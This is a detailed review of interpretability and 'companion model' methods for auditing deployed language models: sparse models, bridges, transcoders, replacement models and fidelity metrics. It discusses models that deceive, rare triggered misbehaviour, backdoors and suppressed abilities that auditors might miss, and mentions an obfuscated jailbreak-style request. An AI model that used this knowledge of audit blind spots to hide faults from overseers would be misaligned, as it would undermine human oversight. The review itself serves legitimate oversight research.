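| Dense, Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m (a public model) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of explained weights was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking, because changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved them by up to 30 percentage points but left the order of the four models the same.

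Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of them may have a clear role that the method could not express, since its Python functions look at a few neighbouring tokens and cannot test, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. But even a weight with a successful description is only partly understood, because the description covers when the weight matters and not what it computes.

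### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model trained by itself is not a companion, because nothing ties it to a particular deployed model. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to create such a tie by training a new sparse model, together with bridges, to match an existing dense model.

A bridge comes before every attention block and every MLP. Its encoder translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's hidden state at the same depth, and its decoder translates in the other direction. The encoder is a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is a single matrix.

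The sparse model still has to learn to predict text, and the bridges have to translate accurately in both directions. Training also includes hybrid forward passes, in which a text runs through one model up to some block, crosses a bridge, and finishes in the other. These passes can start in either the dense or the sparse model. The training penalty grows as the hybrid's predictions move away from the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight blocks, which allows 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures of dense and sparse blocks. To save computation, the researchers trained only on mixtures that switch between models once.

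Hybrid passes link the two models more closely than basic distillation does, because a sparse model that took very different intermediate steps would do badly whenever processing switched from one model to the other partway through a pass.

The researchers tried bridges on a four-layer dense model. In one experiment, they gave it a string that opened with a double quote mark. They had already found a channel in the sparse model's hidden state that distinguished double quote marks from single ones. They worked out how that channel would change if the string had opened with a single mark, sent the change across the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

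The other experiment used a second sparse model, bridged to the same dense one. In code, "while True" is followed by a colon and "return True" by a new line. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model "return True" and pushed one sparse channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker, and they interpret it as a partial edit.

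In both cases, a change that made sense in the sparse model had the intended effect in the dense one. This is evidence that the models share a mechanism, at least for the two channels, which the researchers picked by hand. The experiments tested whether an intervention carries over from one model to another, as other researchers did when they moved steering vectors between ordinary models. Nobody used the sparse model to discover something unknown about the dense one.

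The method is also hard to scale. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to fully interpret a frontier model this way, or to train a readable one from scratch, because sparse networks are unlikely ever to come close to the efficiency of dense ones. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described it as difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, Upadhyay and colleagues would require an analog of at least 5 billion weights for a trillion-weight model.

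Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. One is to train a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that recur in frontier models. The other is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. They think the narrow version could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

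A narrow bridged model is probably the most realistic form of sparse companion, since a developer could state exactly which inputs it covers. But if the deployed model deceived people in situations the developer had not thought to include, the companion would give no reliable evidence about that behavior. Outsiders could not train a bridged model to cover those situations, because training a bridge requires the dense model's weights and activations.

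### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The alternative to training a new model is to translate the activations of an existing one. The basic tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two steps:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

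x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Here x is a list of n activations from the language model, and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function σ sets every strength below a threshold to zero, so only a few features remain active. The second step rebuilds x by adding up the directions of those features. Training rewards an accurate copy x̂ and penalizes the number of active features. Google DeepMind's versions have between about 16,000 and 1 million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time.

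If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can recover the directions, or features, that the model has packed into a smaller number of neurons. Researchers then work out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most. However, the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, and it describes only what the model represents at one point in the network, not how the model computed it.

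A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore replace the MLP, and its few active features show which signals produced the output. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the features only have to model the part of the computation that a single matrix cannot.

These tools are sparse in a different sense from OpenAI's models. Few features are active on any one input, but each may interact with many others. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a very straightforward way to guarantee that the interactions are sparse too. It presents having to train a new model as a drawback that its author's team accepts to get clean circuits.

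### Replacement models

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build what they call a replacement model. Theirs were cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ·a₁ + W₂→ℓ·a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ·aℓ

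where a₁ to aℓ are the features active at each layer so far, and each W is the matrix that carries one layer's features to layer ℓ. An ordinary transcoder has only the last term. With the extra terms, one feature can replace a chain of near-identical features that pass the same signal from layer to layer. The resulting diagrams are shorter, but they can also merge steps that the original model takes separately, a fault that *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model.

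The replacement model is the original with every MLP swapped for the transcoder's prediction. The attention blocks run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two models agreed on the most likely next token 50% of the time, using an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features.

That figure covers only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This selection removes the easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher. The selection also leaves out the original's mistakes, which an auditor would particularly want a companion to reproduce. The copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, was rougher, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7% even with 30 million features, against 11.5% for the research model.

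Because the replacement model often disagrees with the original, the researchers mostly analyze a corrected version that they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much weight each attention head gives each token. They freeze those patterns and the scale factors in the model's normalization steps, then add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was off. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

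With these parts frozen, features affect one another only by addition, so researchers can graph how much each feature contributed to an answer. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote the first letter of its word. The paths met at a feature for producing "DAG".

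The outputs match exactly partly because of the corrections, and Ameisen and colleagues stress that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. The frozen attention also hides some of the most interesting steps. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to text following "(B)", but it did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns.

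The error terms can be just as obstructive. Haiku refused a malware request that was garbled with odd spelling and capital letters, a common way of trying to get past safeguards. Almost everything the graph contained for the garbled words was error, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its cause. Transcoders learn from ordinary text and are likely to do worst on unusual text, which is often what an auditor has to examine.

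These graphs also differ in scope from the circuits in a sparse model. The quote-closing circuit applies to any string in the task. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers explain in a joint account of work on circuit tracing that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

The larger obstacle to a companion requirement is that a replacement model contains much of the model it explains. It cannot run without the original's attention blocks and token vectors, and the corrected version also needs the original MLPs. Publishing a working replacement for a closed model would therefore mean publishing a large share of the closed model's weights. If the developer published only the transcoder, outsiders would have a dictionary of features but no activations from the model to interpret with it.

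### Readable units without a trained replacement

Two studies from 2026 question whether researchers need to train replacement parts at all. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the model's own weight matrices. They approximate a matrix W as the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ A·B

Column i of A and row i of B form one unit. The unit reads from a few inputs, produces a single number, and writes it to a few outputs. Because the full result is the sum of what all the units write, researchers can switch off one unit and see what changes. An algorithm chooses A and B by minimizing the difference between the two sides on a small sample of the model's activations. A variant uses only the weights.

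Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and needed a few thousand tokens of text to match it closely. Transcoders and another trained method needed roughly a million. The circuits from Yan's method also had fewer connections for the same performance. The pattern held for a single matrix in larger models, up to a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters.

They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. The errors accumulated, and the loss on new text was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values brought it down to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens in total, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training.

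This is a large saving, but the comparison has limits. Both models kept about a third of their weights, far more than the 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models. The further training also rewarded predicting the next token correctly, not matching the original GPT-2, so it could have made the replacement a better language model but less like the model it was meant to explain.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues go further and use the model's ordinary neurons. They found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. Sparsity leaves fewer neurons to examine, though each may still respond to several unrelated things.

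Both methods require the original weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model. An auditor with the weights could produce a readable version of the deployed model at a modest cost, without relying on the developer's.

### Tools that laboratories have published

Several laboratories have published readable parts for models that anyone can download. The largest set is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools. Participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic released the Circuit Tracer library, and the joint account by Lindsey and colleagues describes transcoders for three small open models. Alibaba Cloud has announced a set of sparse autoencoders for its Qwen models.

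| Publisher | Tools | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weight-sparse models and their pruned circuits | The small code models in its own study |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2: sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer | Gemma 3 with 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
| Anthropic fellows and collaborators | Circuit Tracer library, with transcoders | Gemma 2 (2 billion), Llama 3 (1 billion), Qwen3 (4 billion) |
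| Alibaba | Qwen-Scope: sparse autoencoders | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |

By the time of the joint account, visitors to Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs like those in the Anthropic study. Several groups reproduced many of the original findings, but Lindsey and colleagues note that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models are often less interesting than those in Haiku. In some cases the error terms still hid the important part of the circuit.

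The choice of tool is also unsettled. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google DeepMind has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, even as it releases its largest collection of them. A law that named a particular technique could soon require developers to supply something researchers had moved on from.

A more flexible rule could ask for a scaled-down copy of the deployed model and whatever tools currently make that copy most readable. Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 is already such a package, except that it isn't linked to a particular Gemini model. The transcoders would approximate the small model, which would itself approximate the deployed one. An auditor with the package could measure how well the transcoders represent the small model, but would need the developer's help, or access to the deployed model, to measure how well the small model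 represents the deployed one.

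## How closeness between companion and original is measured

A companion's fidelity to the original depends on the measure and the inputs used to test it, so an auditor cannot judge from a single number how far to trust the companion. The two models can agree on ordinary questions and differ on rare ones, or give the same answers for different reasons.

### Agreement on outputs

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it for classification tasks as

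fidelity = (inputs on which the two predictions match) / (inputs tested)

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI models, lists studies that compared outputs in this general way as early as 1995.

This measure can be badly misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose a lender's deployed model turns down 50 of 1,000 applicants. A companion that approves everybody agrees with it 950 times, for a fidelity of 95%, but reproduces none of the refusals. Scoring approvals and refusals separately would expose the problem, because the companion would score 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals. *Unifying VXAI* describes such per-class scores for unbalanced data.

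Counting matches also ignores confidence, since probabilities of 51% and 99% both count as a "yes". Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, instead averages the squared difference between the two models' probabilities over a stated distribution of inputs:

D = average of (companion's probability − original's probability)²

Burger trained a small neural network to classify points on a plane and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided. Around each point, Burger fitted a simple surrogate, the usual term for a model that stands in for another. The average disagreement D was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen point, which the surrogate was meant to explain. Only about 4% of the test inputs fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall average.

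Burger also compares the surrogate with a deliberately crude reference model, which here always gave the network's average probability for the neighbourhood:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's D) / (reference's D)

A skill of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means the surrogate did no better than the reference. The surrogates' skill averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 near the chosen points.

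*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) proposes a linearity score of the same form. The surrogate is the straight-line formula that best imitates a network, and the reference always predicts the network's average output. For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. But the surrogate explained only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behavior but missed what made the network more accurate than a linear model. A fault that affects few people could just as easily be in the 8% of variation in the network's output that the surrogate missed.

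Close agreement on outputs is easy to get for small models with few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried models that predict death or dependency in patients, then wrote surrogates for them. The surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the originals' outputs on average, and a typical run took 16 minutes. Language models, however, accept any text, so testers can cover only a tiny part of what users might type.

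### Three levels of agreement between language models

*Surrogate Fidelity*, a 2026 paper by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, is the most direct attempt to measure whether one language model can explain another. It distinguishes between agreement on answers (prediction fidelity), on the parts of the input that drive those answers (attribution fidelity), and on what happens inside the models (mechanistic fidelity).

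For a true-or-false question, they summarize a model's answer by its log-odds:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false")

The log-odds ℓ are zero when the model assigns both answers the same probability, and positive when it assigns "true" the higher one. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so outsiders can calculate ℓ without the weights. Inside the model, ℓ exactly equals z · v, where z is the last hidden state and v is the model's stored vector for "true" minus its stored vector for "false".

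Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between the two models' log-odds over a set of questions. It is 1 when a straight-line formula converts one model's values exactly into the other's, and 0 when no such formula helps predict one from the other.

To measure attribution fidelity, the researchers delete one sentence of the prompt at a time and see how far the log-odds move:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

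They then calculate r² between the two models' values of Δℓ, pooled over all sentences and prompts.

Suppose models A and B read a passage about a bridge and answer whether trains can cross it. Both give "true" a probability of 95% and "false" 5%, so ℓ is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for each. The tester then deletes the only sentence about trains. Model A now gives each answer 50%, so its Δℓ is 2.9. Model B stays at 95%, perhaps because it learned about this bridge in training, so its Δℓ is 0. The models gave the same answer with the full passage, but only model A's answer depended on the deleted sentence. An auditor who had only model A would wrongly expect model B's probability to drop to 50% too.

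Measuring mechanistic fidelity requires access to the internals of both models. Chlenski and colleagues compare how far each deletion moves the last hidden state, how closely that movement aligns with v, and how much attention each model gives to each part of the prompt.

Squared correlation (r²) can be high even when the companion and the deployed model often give different answers. If the companion's log-odds were always the deployed model's plus 3, r² would be 1, yet the companion would answer "true" to many questions that the deployed model answers "false". A tester who relies on r² should also count how often the answers match.

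### What the Meta study found

The study covered four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llama models with 8 billion or more, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These eleven models make 55 pairs. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage to read. Median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and median attribution fidelity was 0.45. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair.

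| Test | Task | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | True-or-false questions about a passage | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | Same | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| WinoGrande | Choosing which of two options fills a blank | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ANLI (three rounds) | Deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or neither | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
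| RACE | Reading comprehension with four choices | 0.79 | 0.33 |

(ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so the researchers used a relative of r² whose values are not directly comparable with those in the other rows.)

Random variation does not explain the low attribution scores. When the researchers ran each model five times, the repeat runs agreed closely enough that any pair could have scored 0.91 or higher on attribution fidelity. The remaining agreement is not due to chance either. For sentences in the passage alone, the median score was 0.40, and it fell to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled one model's values among comparable sentences.

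These medians suggest that models' answers are more alike than their reasons for them, but that depends on how one groups the questions. Any two capable models will have high log-odds on most questions whose correct answer is "true" and low log-odds on most of the others. This alone produces a strong correlation, even if their log-odds are otherwise unrelated. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose answer was "true", median prediction fidelity fell from 0.72 to 0.50, and for "false" it fell to 0.41. Attribution fidelity was 0.43 in both groups. When they kept only the questions in each group that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity, at between 0.51 and 0.56 compared with about 0.2.

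Prediction fidelity over a mixed set of questions therefore largely measures whether both models know the answers. It doesn't even separate pairs of models from the same family from pairs from different families. On BoolQ, the median was 0.71 for same-family pairs and 0.73 for different-family pairs. Attribution fidelity did slightly better, at 0.49 and 0.44. A developer whose companion scored 0.72 for prediction on this test would have shown only that it resembled the deployed model about as much as two of these models typically resemble each other.

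Among the five models whose internals the researchers could inspect, attention agreed very closely between models, with a median r² of 0.90. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions, partly because attention is never negative, whereas deleting a sentence can shift an answer in either direction. When the researchers ignored the direction of the shift, attention explained 20% of the variation in its size, or 14% when they counted only sentences in the passage.

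Deleting a sentence from the passage also moved the models' hidden states by similar amounts (r² of 0.60), but the alignment of those movements with the true-or-false direction v differed considerably between models (r² of 0.14). An auditor who sees the same attention patterns in a companion and a deployed model therefore learns little about whether the same evidence drives their answers. Black-box deletions are more informative, although they require less access.

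In a case study, researchers examined when Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model could explain GPT-4o. They ranked questions about a passage by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the same sentence most influenced both models' answers 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Picking a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time in the top third, and picking the one sharing the most words with the question would have matched 63%. The pattern held for five other models accessed through APIs.

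A companion's behaviour can therefore help an auditor judge which of its explanations to trust, but the method works worst on the deployed model's mistakes. When one of the six models answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the two models' most influential sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. When Qwen made the same mistake, the figure was 66–80%.

Changing the models' instructions produced even less agreement between them than deleting sentences did. On 400 ANLI questions, the researchers replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, with ten alternatives. The models' answers became more alike, with average prediction fidelity rising from 0.39 to 0.48, but the changes in their log-odds had an average r² of only 0.09. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed at 0.84, the log-odds changed in largely unrelated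 ways. Businesses routinely write their own system prompts, so a companion that matches the original under one set of instructions may not match it under a customer's.

### Why a real companion could score differently

None of these models was trained as a companion to another, and distilling a companion from the deployed model might raise the scores considerably. The most closely related models in the study, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters each, reached 0.96 for prediction and 0.83 for attribution. This shows that high scores are possible between models of the same size, but a scaled-down companion would be smaller than the original.

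The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, is a better guide to the effect of shrinking a model. Its median scores against the three larger Llamas were 0.71 and 0.45, almost the same as for all pairs in the study. The smallest Qwen model is about 3.6% of the size of the largest, within the range that Upadhyay and colleagues propose for an analog. Its predictions agreed poorly with those of every other model, but the comparison is a little unfair because a model with half a billion parameters can barely do the task, and the analog of a frontier model would be many times larger.

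Each answer in the study is a single word or letter, so the results may not hold for long answers, computer programs or tasks with many steps. Deleting a sentence can also leave a prompt unlike anything a user would write. This method tests only which parts of the input matter, so two models could have high attribution fidelity and still process the same evidence differently.

Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 models because their APIs don't give users log-probabilities. Outsiders therefore could not apply even the two black-box measures, as the study defines them, to some of the most widely used models. A law that relied on these measures would have to require developers to supply the log-probabilities.

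### Evidence that small models can stand in for large ones

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) reports much better results for explanations borrowed from cheaper models. Liu and colleagues used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two standard methods for finding out which words matter to an answer. Both methods query a model on many versions of an input (here 1,000) with some words removed, then fit a simple formula that predicts the model's answer from the words that remain. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to a small model's answers and checked how often it predicted those of a large model.

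Formulas fitted to Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were over 90% as accurate at predicting GPT-4o's answers as formulas fitted to GPT-4o itself. The tests covered sentiment, multiple-choice questions and short written answers. Using a small model cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%. On the sentiment test, formulas fitted to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen predicted GPT-4o's answers 89% of the time, but accuracy fell to 26% with the half-billion-parameter version, even though its formulas predicted the smaller Qwen's own answers almost perfectly.

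These results conflict less with the Meta study than they seem to, because the measures differ. If removing a few words leaves GPT-4o's answer unchanged in 85% of the altered versions, a formula that treats every word as irrelevant will be right 85% of the time. That formula would get no credit under attribution fidelity, which compares how much each deletion shifts the two models' outputs. Liu and colleagues also use a borrowed explanation only when both models give the same answer to the original input, and otherwise go back to the large model. This is a sensible way to save money, but it leaves out cases that matter to an auditor, where the companion and the deployed model visibly disagree.

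The borrowed explanations were still useful in practice. Liu and colleagues planted misleading examples in GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy on a sentiment test fell below 80%. Removing the examples that a small model's explanations marked as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% with random removal. The small model's explanations thus led to the right decision about the large one, but the fault was in a prompt that both models could read. An auditor may be looking for a fault in the deployed model's weights.

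Other favourable evidence comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization*, in which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change of training data affects small and large language models alike. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted text, on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although the small ones used 175 times less computing power. This held even on tests where the small models chose answers no better than chance.

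The relationship was weaker on two tests of factual question answering, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for models that used 370 times less computing power than the largest. In a separate experiment with image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training example affected the largest model's outputs. Estimates from networks 1,000 times smaller were at most 10% worse than estimates from the largest network, though even the best estimates were only weakly accurate.

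A companion that is poor at a task could therefore still show whether a source of training data makes the deployed model better or worse at it. This test requires retraining the small model with and without that source. A developer could do this easily, but outsiders could not under the analog proposal, which asks laboratories for only a general description of their training data. The largest language model in the study is also tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not extend to frontier models.

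### What a legal standard would have to specify

The analog proposal sets no fidelity standard, but European rules already allow models to be compared on safety. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer need not publish certain safety summaries if its model meets criteria for being "similarly safe or safer". A companion could be as safe as the deployed model and still be a poor guide to how that model works, so a fidelity standard would need its own criteria.

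The standard would first have to specify which claim the companion supports, because that determines how to measure closeness. If a developer offers a companion as evidence of which applicants a lending model rejects, a tester can compare the two models' decisions. If it is evidence of why the model rejects them, the tester has to change the applications and compare how each model's decisions change. The standard should also specify what to change, since deleting words instead of sentences lowered median attribution fidelity on BoolQ from 0.45 to 0.17. To test claims about internal mechanisms, the tester needs access to the internals of both models.

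The choice of test inputs matters as much. A regulator could require separate scores for rare but important cases, such as refusals, so that a good average can't hide poor matches on them. The inputs also have to be possible. When Burger generated artificial records from census data by two common methods, about 73% of them were physically impossible, such as a person with a negative age or one who works more than 168 hours a week. A companion could match the original on thousands of such records and still differ on real people. If the developer knows the test inputs in advance, it can also tune the companion to them.

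A regulator has to compare a score with some reference, and Burger's skill formula would allow that reference to be an unrelated public model of similar size. Suppose the companion's average squared disagreement with the deployed model is 0.02 and the public model's is 0.03. The companion's skill is 1 − 0.02/0.03, or about 0.33, so its disagreement is only a third lower than that of a model outsiders could already download.

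For the pass mark, Liu and colleagues' screening test offers a template. On inputs where the two models agree, they calculate

d = (accuracy of the small model's explanation) − 0.9 × (accuracy of the large model's own explanation)

The small model passes if the 99% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero after at most 50 inputs. Nearly 99% of the models that passed met the 90% mark. A legal version of this test would have to include inputs on which the models disagree.

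The standard would also need a rule for missing probabilities. Many APIs return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so when a model is nearly certain of "true", the figure for "false" may be missing. Chlenski and colleagues left such cases out. When they filled the gaps with an extreme value instead, the median attribution fidelity between open models and those behind APIs fell from 0.40 to 0.17. They regard the lower figure as an artefact, but leaving the cases out removes the questions on which a model is most confident. The standard should also name the exact version of the deployed model and say when to repeat the test. Gemini gave identical results in five runs, but these differed from results the researchers had collected about two months earlier.

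The pass mark is the hardest number to choose, because nobody has established how high a fidelity score must be before findings about a companion become reliable. The clinical audit study suggests a method. It used deliberately flawed copies of each prediction model, so the faults an auditor ought to find were known in advance. A regulator could have a developer plant known faults in copies of a deployed model and make a companion for each copy by the usual method. Auditors would then look for the faults using only the companions, and the regulator could set the pass mark at the score above which auditors usually found the faults.

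## What a companion can miss

Suppose a deployed model misbehaves on one request in 10,000. One companion never misbehaves but gives the same answer as the model to every other request, so the two agree 99.99% of the time. A second companion reproduces the misbehaviour but answers 1% of ordinary requests differently, so it agrees with the model only 99% of the time. Ranking the companions by agreement would put the less useful one first.

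Scoring the rare cases separately solves this only if the tester knows which cases they are. If the behaviour occurs in one request in 10,000, a tester drawing n requests at random will miss it with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 37% after 10,000 draws and about 5% after 30,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would produce the behaviour about 10,000 times a day. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary users never type, random draws will not find it.

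A developer can release such a companion in complete good faith, because it may not know about the behaviour either.

### Agreement that fails on unfamiliar inputs

A companion can also match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) measured this divergence in small transformers trained to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([])[]", with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep.

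The researchers then simplified one attention head in three ways. In one version, they kept only a few of the 32 dimensions of the keys and queries, which determine where the head attends. In another, they clustered the keys and queries and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. In the third, they made the head attend only to the highest-scoring token.

With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed from it considerably. Clustering had a similar effect. The single-token version matched the original on new patterns but not on strings with deeper nesting than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the single-token version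 slightly more often, so an auditor can't correct for the difference by assuming that a simplified model always understates what the original can do.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models had learned from Java, and the simplified versions agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the same function. After the researchers reduced one attention head, which seems to copy earlier words, from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on these words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. They saw no gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

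A companion model likely misses things because the simplification keeps whatever varies most in familiar data, and something that varies little there can still matter a great deal elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues compare this to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with bars could not have shown what those cells do.

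The researchers studied small models and simplified one component at a time. The result applies most directly to companions made by simplifying the deployed model, such as replacement models. A scaled-down copy is a separate network, but distillation also trains it to match the original on inputs the developer has to choose before knowing what users will type.

### Right answers by the wrong route

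Even perfect agreement on every possible input does not show that a companion takes the same steps. Researchers demonstrated this with a hand-built network that answers one question about four inputs, each either 1 or −1: does a differ from b, and does c also differ from d? Its first layer makes the comparisons:

e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

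The second layer has a single neuron that combines them:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the four first-layer values are 1, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features ever activated. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations with the answer "yes" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real network, removing the second layer's neuron removes the answer, but anyone reading the transcoder's diagram would see a lookup table and conclude that the second layer contributes nothing.

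Training encourages this shortcut because it penalizes active features, and an active first-layer feature can also write to later layers with little added penalty. If it writes equally strongly to N layers, the penalty on its outputs grows only with √N, while N separate features would incur about N times the penalty of one. An ordinary transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, kept both steps.

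The same researchers compared the two tools on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as it completed a well-known software licence from memory. The cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorization. The ordinary transcoders suggested that the model was using its general grammar for lists of verbs, with a memorized correction on top. Nobody knows which account is right. The difference matters to an auditor because a model that only memorizes will behave differently on new text from one that applies a general rule.

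The opposite mistake is also possible, as Olah (2025) found in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary work. The original network turned each number in a list into its absolute value, handling every number separately:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

In Olah's experiment, a transcoder, which is an interpretable model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs, normally learned the same method as the original. Olah then made one list, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognized that list and output its answer. An auditor who found this feature would wrongly conclude that the original had memorized the list.

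Olah partly fixed the problem by training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original, each output responds only to its own input. In a transcoder with the memorizing feature, the first three outputs also respond to one another's inputs, so the Jacobians differ. Penalizing this difference removed the feature in this example. Olah does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, because superposition blurs their Jacobians.

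### Suppressed abilities and backdoors

A companion distilled from a deployed model can also miss faults in that model's weights that don't show in its outputs, because the companion learns from the outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard methods. A little more training on Korean quickly restored the ability. They also distilled the suppressed model into a new network of the same size, starting from random weights. This student behaved like its teacher but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never learned it. Experiments with arithmetic gave broadly similar results.

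The student's starting weights determined the result. When the researchers trained the original bilingual model to imitate an English-only model, its outputs matched that model's almost perfectly, but it still regained its Korean quickly.

This could mislead auditors, who may fine-tune a model to find out whether a dangerous ability is gone or merely suppressed. A companion distilled from random weights could pass that test while the deployed model would fail it. The analog proposal might avoid this problem, because the laboratory would train the companion on the original's data before distilling. If the companion is large enough, it could then learn the ability for itself, as the bilingual model did.

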